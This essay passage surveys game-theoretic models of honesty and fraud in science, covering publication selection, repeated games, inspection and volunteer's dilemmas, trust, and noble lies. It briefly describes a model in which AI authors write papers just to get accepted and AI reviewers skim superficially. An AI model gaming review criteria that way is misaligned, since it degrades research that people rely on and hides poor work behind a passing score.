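In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort only reduces a lab's false positives, and journals don't reward labs for avoiding them. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) assume that effort also helps a lab pick better hypotheses to test, because the lab reads widely and works out its theories. In their main example, 1 per cent of the hypotheses are true if a lab makes the minimum effort, and the share rises towards 25 per cent as effort increases. Labs can get positive results honestly by testing true hypotheses, so effort helps them publish.

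Careful methods spread in these simulations, and the false-positive rate fell almost to the lowest level that the field's techniques allowed. When Stewart and Plotkin instead gave every lab the better hypotheses, effort collapsed as it had in the original model, so good hypotheses protected the field only when labs had to work to find them.

The result also requires good techniques. In the main example, the most careful lab must mistake no more than 8 per cent of false hypotheses for true ones. A field with stronger theory can manage with weaker techniques. A small amount of replication also allows this, but only if the field has some theory. Physics seems likely to meet these conditions more easily than a young field with few agreed theories.

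The careless outcome remains stable too, so a field can get stuck at either end. This resembles the stag hunt, but without replication a lab's output in this model depends only on its own effort. A lab at either end publishes less if it moves slightly toward the other.

Careful labs are more vulnerable to a large drop in standards than to a small one. According to Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, a lab that makes the minimum effort and declares everything true gets a paper out of every project, while a careful lab gets one from fewer than three projects in ten. Careful labs survive in the model because new labs differ only a little from their parents. A newcomer that dropped all standards at once would outpublish them, unless other labs checked the work and the penalties were heavy. Stewart and Plotkin warn that bad science is always a danger, and their result offers little reassurance about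 committed cheats.

Other replies change the rules by which labs succeed. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, replicated the decline in Smaldino and McElreath's model and then added random audits, which they consider promising. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens argued in 2019 that open science and modified funding lotteries can slow the selection of bad methods. A modified lottery awards grants at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard, so a longer publication list no longer brings more funding. Making the contest between labs less extreme isn't enough, since Kohrt and colleagues report that the decline also occurred when labs reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, without the contest among ten.

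Another objection is that the predicted rise in output may not have happened. Smaldino and McElreath cite a finding that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had 12.5 publications on average in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, points out that CVs also get longer when teams get larger. If 100 researchers write 100 papers with two authors each, the average CV lists two papers. With four authors per paper, it lists four, although the total is still 100 papers.

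Leibel examined the first ten years of publications by more than 200,000 researchers at Western institutions, in five fields of science, engineering and health. Recent cohorts appeared on more papers than earlier ones, but once he divided the credit among co-authors, output per person was flat or falling in every field. In the table above, output rises more than eightfold as effort falls from 75 to 1, so Leibel's finding counts against the idea that labs have been steadily putting less work into each paper since the 1990s. The finding doesn't rule out selection. Journals may demand more work per paper than they used to, which would hide a loss of care. Selection may also favour researchers who collect co-authorships, which would lengthen CVs without necessarily making the research worse. Studies that compare researchers under more and less pressure test the causal claim more directly.

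### Selection among journals

Journals compete too, and what makes them successful depends on who pays, as the anthropologist Thomas Morgan explains in The Scientist's *'Publish or Perish' Selection Pressures Shape Science Publishing*. When libraries pay subscriptions, a journal that prints poor work loses readers, so it has a reason to be selective. Many open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, instead charge authors for each paper published. A prestigious journal can still be selective and charge more than $10,000 a paper. A journal without prestige can't charge that much, so it has to publish more papers, which favours faster reviewing and higher acceptance rates.

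Morgan says that a minority of scientists have adapted to these journals by using AI to produce poor papers quickly, because the lenient journals accept them and the papers count towards their careers until someone exposes them. Morgan and Smaldino (2025), in *Author-paid publication fees corrupt science and should be abandoned*, call for an end to the fees. Their verbal argument is plausible, but they don't simulate a population of journals, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect is compared with the pull of prestige.

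*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does provide a mathematical model, though of authors and reviewers instead of journals. The paper is about AI authors and reviewers, but the model also applies to people. Authors either write papers designed to get accepted or do riskier exploratory research. Reviewers either read carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. Whichever practice is rewarded more becomes more common.

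If *y* is the share of reviews that are superficial, an author gains α + β*y* by writing for acceptance instead of exploring. If *x* is the share of authors who write for acceptance, a reviewer gains γ + κ*x* by skimming, because more such papers mean a heavier workload. If α is −1 and β is 4, authors do better by writing for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. If γ is −1 and κ is 2, reviewers do better by skimming once more than half of authors write for acceptance. When both shares are below their thresholds, the field returns to exploratory research and careful reviewing. When both are above, it moves to writing for acceptance and superficial reviewing, and stays there. If only one is above, the outcome depends on the starting point and on how quickly each group adjusts.

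These numbers are invented, and Liu and colleagues' simulations also use illustrative values, so the model doesn't show that any real conference is near a threshold. It does suggest that a temporary subsidy for careful reviewing could have a permanent effect if it pushed the field across the threshold, while the effect of a smaller subsidy would fade once the money ran out. In a field that has settled at the bad extreme, if only one author returns to exploratory research, reviewers will barely read it, and if only one reviewer starts reading carefully, that reviewer will have more work and a pile of formulaic papers to review.

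## The view that repeated dealings keep researchers honest

Most of the models described so far leave out the fact that scientists expect to meet again. A researcher in a small specialism may deal with the same few dozen people for thirty years. They review her papers and grant applications, lend her materials, write papers with her and advise the committees that might hire her. If she cheats them now, she may lose their help for the rest of her career. On this view, cheating helps a researcher in any one year but harms her over a lifetime, so researchers can stay honest without being unusually virtuous.

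### How much the future has to count

Nash sketched the argument in his comments on the first prisoner's dilemma experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described a strategy that game theorists now call GRIM, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. He noted that two players using GRIM are in equilibrium if the game has no fixed last round.

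Suppose A and B both use GRIM in Chakraborty's game, where T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Let δ be the discount factor. If A stays honest, she gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ) in total. If she cheats, she gets T now. From then on B rushes, her best reply is to rush as well, and she gets P in every later round. That is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good as cheating when

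δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With Chakraborty's numbers, honesty is worth at least as much as cheating only when the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a lifetime of honesty is worth 30 and cheating is worth 22. At δ = 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.3.

Nash also saw that δ can stand either for interest, because people prefer rewards sooner, or for the chance that the game continues. The chance of continuing probably matters more in academic life. If a postdoctoral researcher has a 60 per cent chance of still being in the field next round, her δ can't be higher than 0.6, however patient she is. On average she has two and a half rounds left, counting the present one, while a professor whose δ is 0.9 has ten. Someone who has already decided to leave has no later rounds to lose.

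Even when δ is high enough to sustain honesty, researchers may not be honest. If each expects the others to rush in every round, rushing is the best reply, so everyone rushing is also an equilibrium.

### When cheating may go unnoticed

GRIM works as described only if B sees what A did. Usually B sees only a finished paper. Let *q* be the chance that B notices when A cheats. Cheating once gains A the difference between T and R. If B notices, A loses the difference between R and P in every later round, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating stops paying when *q* times that loss is at least as large as the gain, or

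*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

At δ = 0.9, losing one point a round from the next round onwards is equivalent to losing 9 points today. Cheating gains 1 point, so a detection rate of about 11 per cent is enough to deter it. At δ = 0.6, the same loss is equivalent to only 1.5 points today, so B has to notice cheating about 67 per cent of the time.

Colleagues could also punish a cheat more harshly than by rushing in return. If they expel her from the field and she gets 0 points from then on, she loses three points a round instead of one, and the required detection rate falls by two-thirds.

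| Discount factor | Average rounds left, with this one | Detection needed if a cheat drops from 3 to 2 | Detection needed if a cheat drops from 3 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 67% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11% | 4% |

The bottom row is the strongest support for this view. Colleagues can miss 24 out of 25 cheats and still give a researcher with a secure career enough reason to be honest, as long as they expel the one they catch, but they would barely deter someone on a short contract.

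One generous assumption behind these figures is that cheating brings only one point more than honesty, and only in the round when it happens. If a fabricated result wins its author a permanent post, the gain could be far larger. With T at 10 instead of 4, a researcher whose δ is 0.9 is deterred only if colleagues catch at least 78 per cent of cheats, or 26 per cent if they expel those they catch.

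Another assumption is that colleagues notice cheating immediately or not at all. Verbeck (2018), in *The Inspection Game in Science*, recalls a well-known 2010 economics paper on government debt and growth, whose exaggerated result came partly from a mishandled spreadsheet. A graduate student found the mistake in 2013. That was an honest error, but fabricated data can surely go unnoticed for as long. If exposure comes three rounds late, the 11 per cent in the table rises to at least 15 per cent. For the researcher with δ = 0.6, even certain exposure followed by expulsion is then not quite enough to deter cheating.

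The calculation also assumes that nobody falsely accuses an honest researcher. Suppose colleagues wrongly conclude, in one round out of twenty, that an honest researcher has cheated. Honesty then protects her future less, because she may be punished anyway and cheating only adds to that risk. At δ = 0.9, with the milder punishment, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 11 to 21 per cent. This matters in fields where outsiders can't easily tell a sincere result that fails to replicate from an invented one.

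### From retaliation to reputation

The philosopher Michel Blais applied repeated games to science in 1987. According to Miller and Freiman's summary in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, he argued that telling another researcher the truth is like cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Researchers who reward reliable colleagues and punish unreliable ones are playing a version of tit for tat. Blais held that this strategy is stable and may explain how scientific collaboration is possible.

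Tit for tat is more forgiving than GRIM. In Chakraborty's game, a researcher who cheats a tit-for-tat player once and then goes back to being honest gains one point now and loses two in the next round, after which both are honest again. She is deterred if δ is at least 0.5, as before. Mistakes still hurt both players, though. If A wrongly thinks that B has cheated and retaliates, B retaliates in the next round, A in the round after, and so on, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

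Blais's argument concerns pairs of researchers, and Bornmann and Osório extend it to whole fields. In their example, a researcher who does very little on the first paper from a joint project needs to show that he will work hard on the second if he wants to stay on the team. His reputation is also an economic asset, because people outside the team hear how he behaved. If he damages it, others stop inviting him to collaborate, and his publications and funding suffer. Bornmann and Osório therefore think that researchers who share data and information are protecting their long-term interests and need not be altruistic. They draw on the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, who in 1994 described science as a reward system built on reputation, in which researchers compete for priority, disclose what they find and deal with each other repeatedly.

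Exclusion suits honest researchers better than retaliation in kind, which would mean fabricating papers themselves. Game theorists have studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player may decline to play, for a payoff between those for mutual defection (P) and mutual cooperation (R). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defecting is no longer dominant here, since the best reply to a defector is not to play.

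But the cheat also gets the payoff for not playing when an honest partner drops him. If that payoff is 2.5, he loses only half a point a round, and at δ = 0.9 the detection rate needed to deter him doubles to 22 per cent. A single partner who walks away punishes him less than one who stays and retaliates. Bornmann and Osório's argument holds only if most of the field walks away, so that he has nobody else to turn to.

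Some historical evidence suggests that researchers do hear about each other's lapses. Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, describes the geneticists who bred fruit flies in the early twentieth century and sent each other stocks of useful mutants. They expected anyone who received flies to tell the donor what he was doing with them. Gert Bonnier once failed to do this. When he later asked another geneticist, Curt Stern, for stocks, Stern hesitated and wrote to a colleague, Otto Mohr, to ask whether Bonnier could be trusted. So Bonnier's lapse with one donor nearly lost him the help of another, as Bornmann and Osório would expect. Mohr's answer fits their account less well, since he vouched for Bonnier's grasp of scientific etiquette and did not mention Bonnier's interests.

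The philosopher David Hull suggested that scientists have a selfish reason to punish cheating even when they are not the victims. Someone who steals an idea hurts mainly the person who had it, whereas a fabricated result can waste the time of anyone who builds on it. Scientists therefore have more reason to punish fabrication than theft.

If Hull is right, reputation should deter the milder forms of cheating much less than it deters inventing data. A salami-sliced paper wastes a few minutes of each reader's time, and a guest author does most readers no harm. Hardly anyone would refuse to work with a colleague over either. Colleagues may not think of hasty work as an offence at all.

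### People who cannot retaliate

Frost-Arnold's main complaint is that threats protect only people who can make them. She imagines a doctoral student, Lauri, whose department has one specialist in her subject. Lauri can't realistically change supervisor, and she has seen other students suffer for reporting fraudulent professors. If her supervisor mistreats her, she has nothing to withhold. She trusts him anyway, because she can't get a doctorate otherwise, and Frost-Arnold doesn't think this is irrational.

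A defender of the repeated-game view could answer that Lauri's supervisor will want more students after her. If applicants hear how he treated Lauri, the damage to his reputation punishes him in a way she can't. This is a reasonable answer for departments where students talk freely and have other places to go, but it doesn't help Lauri much, because her university exercises little oversight and her fellow students have learned to keep quiet.

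Some researchers can't tell whether anyone has cheated them. Scientists who collaborate across disciplines often lack the expertise to check each other's work, so *q* may be close to zero for the partner best placed to retaliate. Others find out too late. Milislav Demerec, a fly geneticist, spent years working towards chromosome maps of one fruit fly species. He sent fly stocks to a group at the University of Kyoto for what he understood to be a different study. In 1936 the group announced that it had completed the kind of chromosome maps that Demerec and a colleague were still working on. Demerec could refuse to send more flies, but he could not recover the years he had spent on the maps.

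Miller and Freiman cite two further objections from other philosophers. Frost-Arnold, in later work, pointed out that researchers sometimes ask each other for information only once, and a single request isn't a repeated game. John Hardwig argued in 1991 that institutions often have no sanctions against fraud, or only ineffective ones. Hardwig's objection bears on the table above. If a cheat who is exposed keeps her job and most of her collaborators, and loses only a quarter of a point a round, colleagues must catch 44 per cent of cheats to deter her even at δ = 0.9. A later section examines how often universities and journals catch and punish cheats.

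Frost-Arnold also asks how cooperation could begin between strangers. The first person to share a valuable stock of flies has no past dealings to go on. If she spells out a threat ("share with me or I will cut you off"), she shows distrust and may spoil the relationship. If she says nothing, the other person may not realise that cheating has consequences. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that she should cooperate even if she thinks her chances in the present case are small, because her gains in later rounds will make up for a first loss. Frost-Arnold replies that this can't be right when that loss is large enough.

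Chakraborty's game supports both of them, depending on the stakes. Suppose δ is 0.9, and B is either a GRIM player or someone who always cheats. If A starts honestly and plays GRIM herself, she gets 30 against the GRIM player and 19 against the cheat. If she cheats from the start, she gets 22 and 20. Starting honestly is better as long as the chance that B plays GRIM is above one in nine, which is close to what Rescher claims. Now suppose A loses a whole research programme the first time she is betrayed, so that S is −20 for that round. Starting honestly against a cheat then gets her −2 in total, and she should do it only if she is at least 73 per cent sure that B plays GRIM. Demerec's loss was probably nearer to the second case. Rescher's advice seems sound for the small favours that begin most working relationships.

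Frost-Arnold developed these arguments in *Moral trust & scientific collaboration* (2013), where she concludes that scientists who can't rely on a colleague's self-interest may reasonably rely on his moral character. She objects to the claim that self-interest explains all the cooperation we see, though she doesn't deny that it keeps many people honest.

### Retaliation in a crowd

In a two-player game, retaliation harms only the cheater, but in a field of a hundred, a researcher who responds to a cheater by rushing out her own papers also takes jobs and journal space from honest colleagues. Those who didn't see the original offence will think she started it, and some of them may retaliate against her.

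Cooperation under GRIM is especially fragile in large groups. Suppose all hundred researchers in a field will rush for ever once they see anyone rush, and each has a 1 per cent chance in any year of rushing, or of seeming to. The chance that cooperation collapses in the first year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Under a more tolerant rule, such as rushing only when a fifth of the field does, cooperation would survive isolated cheats, but the rule would not deter them.

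Exclusion avoids this problem because it affects only the person excluded. It works for cheating that requires a partner, such as free-riding on a joint project or misusing borrowed materials. It works less well in the contest that Chakraborty's table describes. An honest applicant who refuses to write papers with a rival because he pads his publication list must still compete with him for a job. The hiring committee could turn him down, but its members may never have dealt with him and may not know which of his papers are any good. If they count papers, they reward the padding that his colleagues are trying to punish.

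### Who does the checking

So far *q* has been a fixed number, but in practice cheating comes to light only if somebody reanalyses the data or repeats the experiment. A large readership looks like a powerful safeguard. If each of 20 readers independently has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a fake, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, far more than is needed to deter a researcher with a secure career.

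Verbeck thinks this reasoning is too simple, because readers decide whether to check. Checking takes the reader's time, but everyone in the field benefits if she finds a problem. So each reader would like somebody else to do it, a situation known as a volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose that a paper is faked, that exposing it is worth 5 to every reader, whoever does the work, and that checking always succeeds but takes 1 from the checker's payoff. A single reader will check. With two readers, in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each skips the check 20 per cent of the time, so both skip it, letting the fake escape, 4 per cent of the time. The fake escapes about 17 per cent of the time with ten readers and nearly 20 per cent with a hundred. In Verbeck's fuller model, the amount of undetected faulty work can also increase with the number of interested readers, and an author may even fake more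 boldly to attract a larger audience.

Verbeck gets this result by assuming that the personal reward for exposing a fake is too small to make every reader want to check. Free-riding should be less of a problem where young scientists can build a reputation by exposing a famous paper. Checking can also be a by-product of ordinary work. When the South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk and his colleagues claimed in *Science* in 2005 that they had cloned human embryonic stem cells, other researchers tried and failed to repeat the work, and the journal retracted the paper within months. Frost-Arnold cites the philosopher Jonathan Adler, who calls the everyday version of this "implicit replication". People test a result by building on it, so a paper that nobody builds on never gets this kind of test.

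Free-riding on checks also affects how well punishment deters fraud. Lacetera and Zirulia's contest between a scientist who may cheat and a reader who may check is a form of inspection game. Suppose a single author gains 1 from an undetected fake and loses 1 from an exposed one. He is then indifferent between faking and honesty when a single reader checks half the time. If the reader gives up 1 to check a paper and gains 5 by exposing a fake, she is indifferent between checking and not checking when a fifth of papers are fake. At those rates neither gains by changing, so they settle there.

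If the author's penalty rises from 1 to 9, the reader checks only a tenth of the time, which is enough to keep him indifferent between faking and honest work, but a fifth of papers are still fake. Verbeck describes this as a general feature of the basic inspection game, in which a harsher punishment reduces monitoring but doesn't change the rate of cheating.

This undermines the most encouraging column of the table above. Expelling cheats reduces the detection rate needed to deter them. But if colleagues check only when they expect to gain by it, they will check less as cheating becomes riskier, until detection falls to the new, lower threshold and cheating is worthwhile again. The argument doesn't apply to people who check for other reasons, such as a funder that audits a fixed share of papers every year or a scientist who checks because she needs the result.

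Zollman (2019) argues in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist* that scientists with purely intellectual goals can still face social dilemmas. A scientist who cared only about the truth, but had a promising experiment of her own, would still prefer that somebody else spend the month checking a doubtful paper.

Cooperation can break down when people behave well but leave it to others to punish cheats, a problem theorists call second-order free riding. The evolutionary theorists Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd argued in 2004 that a system in which people help only those with a good reputation can avoid this problem. Refusing to help a known cheat saves effort, so nobody has to be persuaded to do it. But someone still has to discover the cheating, which takes effort.

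Bruner (2013), in *Policing Epistemic Communities*, is more hopeful about discovery as well. He modelled scientists who do their own research and can also investigate their peers' findings, and found that this policing can in many cases keep honesty at a high level. His result is compatible with Verbeck's, since both depend on what a scientist gains and loses by exposing a colleague.

Peer reviewers do much of the checking before a paper appears, and Bornmann and Osório describe peer review as a volunteer's dilemma too. A researcher does best in the short run by submitting papers and declining to review others'. Anonymity also protects a reviewer who delays a competitor's paper or approves a friend's too easily, because the author can't respond in a later round. Some publishers, including *eLife* and EMBO Press, now publish reviewers' reports, which at least lets others see how carefully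 a paper was reviewed.

Repeated dealings can also discourage checking. *Collusive and Adversarial Replication* models the decision whether to replicate a given paper, and finds that fields with closer social ties publish a higher proportion of false discoveries. In a small field, a researcher who wrote a doubtful paper may review the replicator's next grant application or examine her students. She has a selfish reason to leave him alone, and he has the same reason to leave her alone. Larger and more diverse fields are more likely to develop an adversarial culture, in which people challenge each other's results. But their members deal with each other less often, so a threat to withdraw cooperation counts for less.

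## The view that honesty rests on character and shared norms

Researchers in large fields routinely believe colleagues they have never met and could not punish. A biologist who reads that a drug slowed a tumour's growth assumes that somebody ran the experiment and got that result. She would have little reason to assume this if fear of retaliation were all that kept researchers honest. Some philosophers and sociologists conclude that most researchers tell the truth because they think they ought to, and because their training taught them to think so.

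The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of what that training passes on. In 1942 he described four norms of science. Scientists should treat findings as common property, judge claims without regard to who makes them, put the advance of knowledge before private gain, and examine every claim critically before accepting it. He thought scientists kept to these norms partly because colleagues punish those who don't, and partly because breaking a norm they have absorbed troubles them, not because they were unusually virtuous. Only the second reason still applies when nobody is looking. Merton knew that this motive could fail, and Bright (2016), in *On Fraud*, counts him among the many sociologists who blamed fraud on the competition for credit.

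### Depending on a colleague's character

John Hardwig's argument, first set out in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), starts from the division of labour. In *Trust in Science* (2020), the philosopher Kristina Rolin describes the situation he had in mind. One scientist needs evidence that a colleague has, and it makes more sense for her to take his word than to spend years learning to gather and understand the evidence herself. Hardwig drew the moral consequence in a 1991 paper. If she believes a result only because her colleague says he has good reasons for it, her belief is no better than his honesty, competence and care, so she has to judge him to judge the result.

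Frost-Arnold doubts that threats can explain all the cooperation in science, and she offers an account of trust. When we trust someone, she argues, we plan on the assumption that he will do what we expect, whether we believe it or only adopt it as a working assumption. We also think that our relationship morally obliges him to do it. This is why a student whose supervisor abandons her feels betrayed, while a passenger whose train is late feels annoyed.

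Her example is Monica, a doctoral student as powerless as Lauri, who trusted her supervisor because she had no other way to get a doctorate. Monica can't punish her supervisor either, but she has evidence that her supervisor is a morally upstanding professional, perhaps that the supervisor once refused to abandon an earlier student when money was short. A student rarely knows enough about a supervisor's grants to work out whether keeping her on is in the supervisor's interest, so a record like that may be the best guide she has. Frost-Arnold makes a similar case in *Moral trust & scientific collaboration*, using the history of mid-twentieth-century industrial laboratories.

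One objection is that the supervisor only wanted to look honourable. Frost-Arnold replies that people with a real sense of duty act on it even without an audience, and that we are fairly good at recognising them. The first claim is plausible, but the second is doubtful. Fraud depends on what a colleague does alone with his data, and his record consists mostly of things other people saw him do.

Frost-Arnold also warns that a sense of duty may not cover every task. Anyone who relies on a colleague's professional ethics needs to know whether the colleague thinks they apply to a given task, and how he weighs them against his own interests. A researcher may be scrupulous about data yet see nothing wrong with adding the head of department's name to a paper.

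Conscience can motivate researchers to help others when ambition and curiosity don't. Rolin (2017), in *Scientific Community*, describes archaeologists who use traditional flood stories as evidence about real floods. Folklorists know that similar stories occur almost everywhere, so they are poor evidence about any one place. Science would benefit if a folklorist told the archaeologists this, but she would get at best a line in somebody's acknowledgements, and it wouldn't advance her own research. Rolin argues that she has a reason to do it only if she thinks she owes it to them, out of respect for people who are trying to know something. The example shows that a moral motive would be useful in science, but it doesn't show how many folklorists have one.

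### Why rewarding replication may not restore trust

The philosopher Hugh Desmond argues that scientists could not deserve the trust they now give each other if they were known to care only about credit. In *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust*, he defines default trust as believing a competent colleague's claim unless it conflicts with something one already believes. A scientist who trusts in this way may suspect a mistake, but not a lie. If she learns that a whole field uses weak methods, she will have less confidence in its results without doubting anybody's honesty. If she learns that a tobacco company paid the scientist who says smoking is harmless, she will doubt that scientist's honesty.

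Desmond thinks peer review and collaboration both depend on default trust. Reviewers look for errors of method and reasoning, and usually can't tell from a manuscript whether the data are real. The psychologist Diederik Stapel fabricated results repeatedly without reviewers noticing. A scientist who builds on a partner's analysis can ask questions about it, but must eventually either trust the partner or redo the work.

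If researchers wanted only credit, and everyone knew this, a researcher with a finding would publish whichever version she expected to earn the most credit, whether bold or modest, precise or vague, well or poorly supported. Heesen's lone scientist does this in a mild form by giving up some reliability for speed. Desmond sees no threat to trust in that case, since someone who avoids perfectionism may still be doing her honest best.

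The trouble comes from two features he adds to Heesen's model. Claims differ in significance, which affects whether anybody tries to replicate them. Scientists published about 2.5 million papers in 2014, and nobody will repeat most of those studies. Claims also differ in how clearly a replication could settle them. If the data are complicated, or the author leaves out a crucial limiting condition, a second study may neither confirm nor refute the first.

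Other scientists may replicate a published claim, refute it, test it without settling the matter, or never test it. Desmond assumes that a replicated claim earns the most credit and a refuted one the least. He ranks undecided claims above untested ones because claims that nobody thinks worth testing usually appear in minor journals, while undecided claims may appear in famous ones. A researcher's expected credit is the average credit for these four outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

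Desmond gives no numbers, but a made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose a replicated claim earns its author 10 points, an undecided one 6, an untested one 2 and a refuted one −10. A researcher is 60 per cent sure of her claim. She can state it precisely, so that any test will settle it, or vaguely, so that no test will. If somebody tests the claim, she can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points from the precise version and 6 from the vague one.

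When there is a 10 per cent chance of a test, the precise version is worth 2 to her and the vague one 2.4. If funders pay for enough replications to raise that chance to 90 per cent, the precise version is still worth 2 but the vague one is worth 5.6, so the extra replication gives her a stronger reason to be vague. She does better with the precise version only if she is more than 80 per cent sure of her claim, and that threshold stays the same no matter how many studies other people repeat.

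Desmond describes a researcher who starts with the most significant version of an idea and tries to make it replicable. If that fails, she tries to make it too vague to refute. If that fails too, she starts again with a less significant version. When she has invested too much to give up, she ends up with a claim just dull enough to escape attention.

Her colleagues know all this, so they can safely believe her only when a claim is both highly significant and easy to test. Desmond calls this qualified trust. They can look for signs of testability, such as detailed procedures or shared raw data. They would have to be wary of everything else, including much of what their own collaborators tell them, and he thinks this would end close collaboration.

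The argument is weakest in the credit it assigns to undecided claims. If journals and hiring committees gave them no more credit than untested ones, 2 instead of 6, the researcher would choose precision whenever she was more than 60 per cent sure. If they treated a claim that nobody could settle as harshly as a refuted one, she would always choose precision. Journals that require full procedures and raw data before publication go some way towards this. Desmond assumes that an experienced author can hide the vagueness from reviewers, which may often be true, but better reviewing could make it harder. He gives good reason to think that paying for replications isn't enough, but he doesn't show that every reform of incentives would fail.

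Desmond also holds that credit-seeking can't explain the trust we see among scientists. But scientists may trust each other out of habit, or because they have no time to check. Their trust can also be misplaced, as it was when reviewers trusted Stapel. Desmond's argument works only if most of this trust is deserved, which depends on how many researchers cheat. He limits his conclusion to an extreme culture of credit-seeking, and he allows that a little distrust may be good for science.

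### When researchers care about the truth

Bright built a model to test whether researchers who cared about truth as well as credit would commit less fraud, and found that they can commit more. Others had already called for researchers to care more about truth. In 2012 the psychologist Brian Nosek and two colleagues proposed making the motive to get things right as strong as the motive to publish. The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois had gone further in 1898, arguing that the only aim of science should be to discover the truth.

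In Bright's model, several researchers study a question with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether raising the minimum wage increases unemployment. One answer is true. Each researcher's study privately points her to one of the answers. She then publishes an answer, and Bright counts it as fraud if it differs from the one her study gave. The field adopts whichever published answer wins a kind of election.

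Suppose three researchers publish answers and the majority answer wins. The third researcher's result is no, but she is convinced that the true answer is yes, because she has read strong earlier evidence or suspects a problem with her sample. The table gives her payoffs for three motives if yes is true. She may want only credit, which goes to anyone whose published answer wins. She may want credit for a true answer. Or she may want only that the field adopts the truth.

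| What she wants | Colleagues split, she reports no (honest) | Colleagues split, she reports yes (fraud) | Both colleagues say yes, she reports no (honest) | Both colleagues say yes, she reports yes (fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Credit for a true answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The field to adopt the truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a researcher's colleagues disagree, her paper decides the matter. If she wants credit, she will be on the winning side whatever she reports, so even a tiny risk of punishment makes honesty her best choice. If she cares only about the truth, she has a reason to fabricate, because reporting her data honestly would lead the field to the wrong answer. Bright calls this kind of fabrication a noble lie.

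When both colleagues say yes, the incentives reverse. The credit-seeker lies to join the majority, while the pure truth-seeker can't change the outcome, so any small risk keeps her honest. The researcher with mixed motives lies in both cases. Bright proves that, in general, a pure truth-seeker has a reason to lie in fewer situations than someone who wants both truth and credit, which partly supports Du Bois. So a love of truth removes a temptation to lie from researchers with no influence but creates one for researchers whose papers can sway a field, and whose false results do the most damage.

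She may lie even if she isn't certain the answer is yes. Let *p* be the probability she gives to yes after seeing her own data, and let *c* be the loss she expects from committing fraud, relative to the value she places on the field being right. When her paper is decisive, lying is worth *p* − *c* and honesty is worth 1 − *p*, so she lies if *p* is greater than (1 + *c*)/2. If *c* is 0.1, she lies once she is more than 55 per cent sure. If *c* is 0.5, she has to be more than 75 per cent sure, and if *c* is 1, she never lies.

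Bright draws some historical support from Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison's work on early scientific atlases. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, atlas compilers drew plants and crystals in an ideal or typical form because they feared readers would mistake the oddities of one specimen for features of the whole kind. The example shows that scientists have altered what they saw for the sake of the truth. But the compilers could be open about it because their colleagues considered it good practice, which makes their case quite different from secretly inventing data.

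The model also leaves out that a truth-seeker with awkward data would probably first publish her result and explain why she doubts it, or put it aside and repeat the study. Bright's researchers must announce a single answer, and their readers count answers without weighing the evidence behind them. This may be a fair picture of policymakers who read only headlines, but it fits specialists less well, since they would want to know about the faulty sample.

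Noble lies work badly when many people tell them. Suppose ten researchers have all learned the same early theory, and each replaces a contrary result with the expected one. Readers then see ten studies that support the theory and don't learn that all ten results contradicted it. Anyone who cared about the truth and foresaw this would want a rule against such lies, even if she thought her own lie would help.

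Bright also proves that a researcher who always believed her own data over everything else would never need to lie to promote the truth. He doesn't recommend this, because she would have to ignore what everyone else had found. He proposes instead a communal duty to report honestly, which is closer to Rolin's moral motive than to a love of truth. Someone who respects her readers as people capable of weighing reasons gives them her data instead of deciding for them what they should believe, as the noble liar does.

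Zollman shows that truth-seekers can fail to cooperate even when nobody lies. In one example, Ann and Bob disagree about whether their favourite author will finish a series of books. Ann puts the probability at 0.1 and Bob at 0.75, and they have run out of arguments. Each cares as much about the accuracy of the other's beliefs as about the accuracy of their own.

Zollman measures accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises a belief by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Ann thinks the probability is *a*, the penalty she expects for someone who believes *c* is

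*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = *a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so Ann can judge any belief by the second term, the square of its distance from her own.

Suppose Ann and Bob can each keep their original belief or move to the average, 0.425. If neither moves, Bob is 0.65 away from Ann's original view, and she counts a loss of 0.65², or about 0.42. If both move, each is 0.325 away from it, and she counts a total loss of about 0.21, so she would rather they both compromised. But the loss is only 0.11 if Bob moves alone, and 0.53 if she does. Whatever Bob does, Ann expects a lower total loss if she keeps her belief. Bob's losses are the same, because he is equally far from Ann. Both therefore keep their original beliefs, though each thinks the pair would have done better if both had moved.

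This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same calculation works for any two different probabilities. Zollman states the result for a class of accuracy measures that includes the Brier score. Ann defects because she honestly thinks that Bob is wrong and that her being wrong too would help neither of them, so she isn't being selfish.

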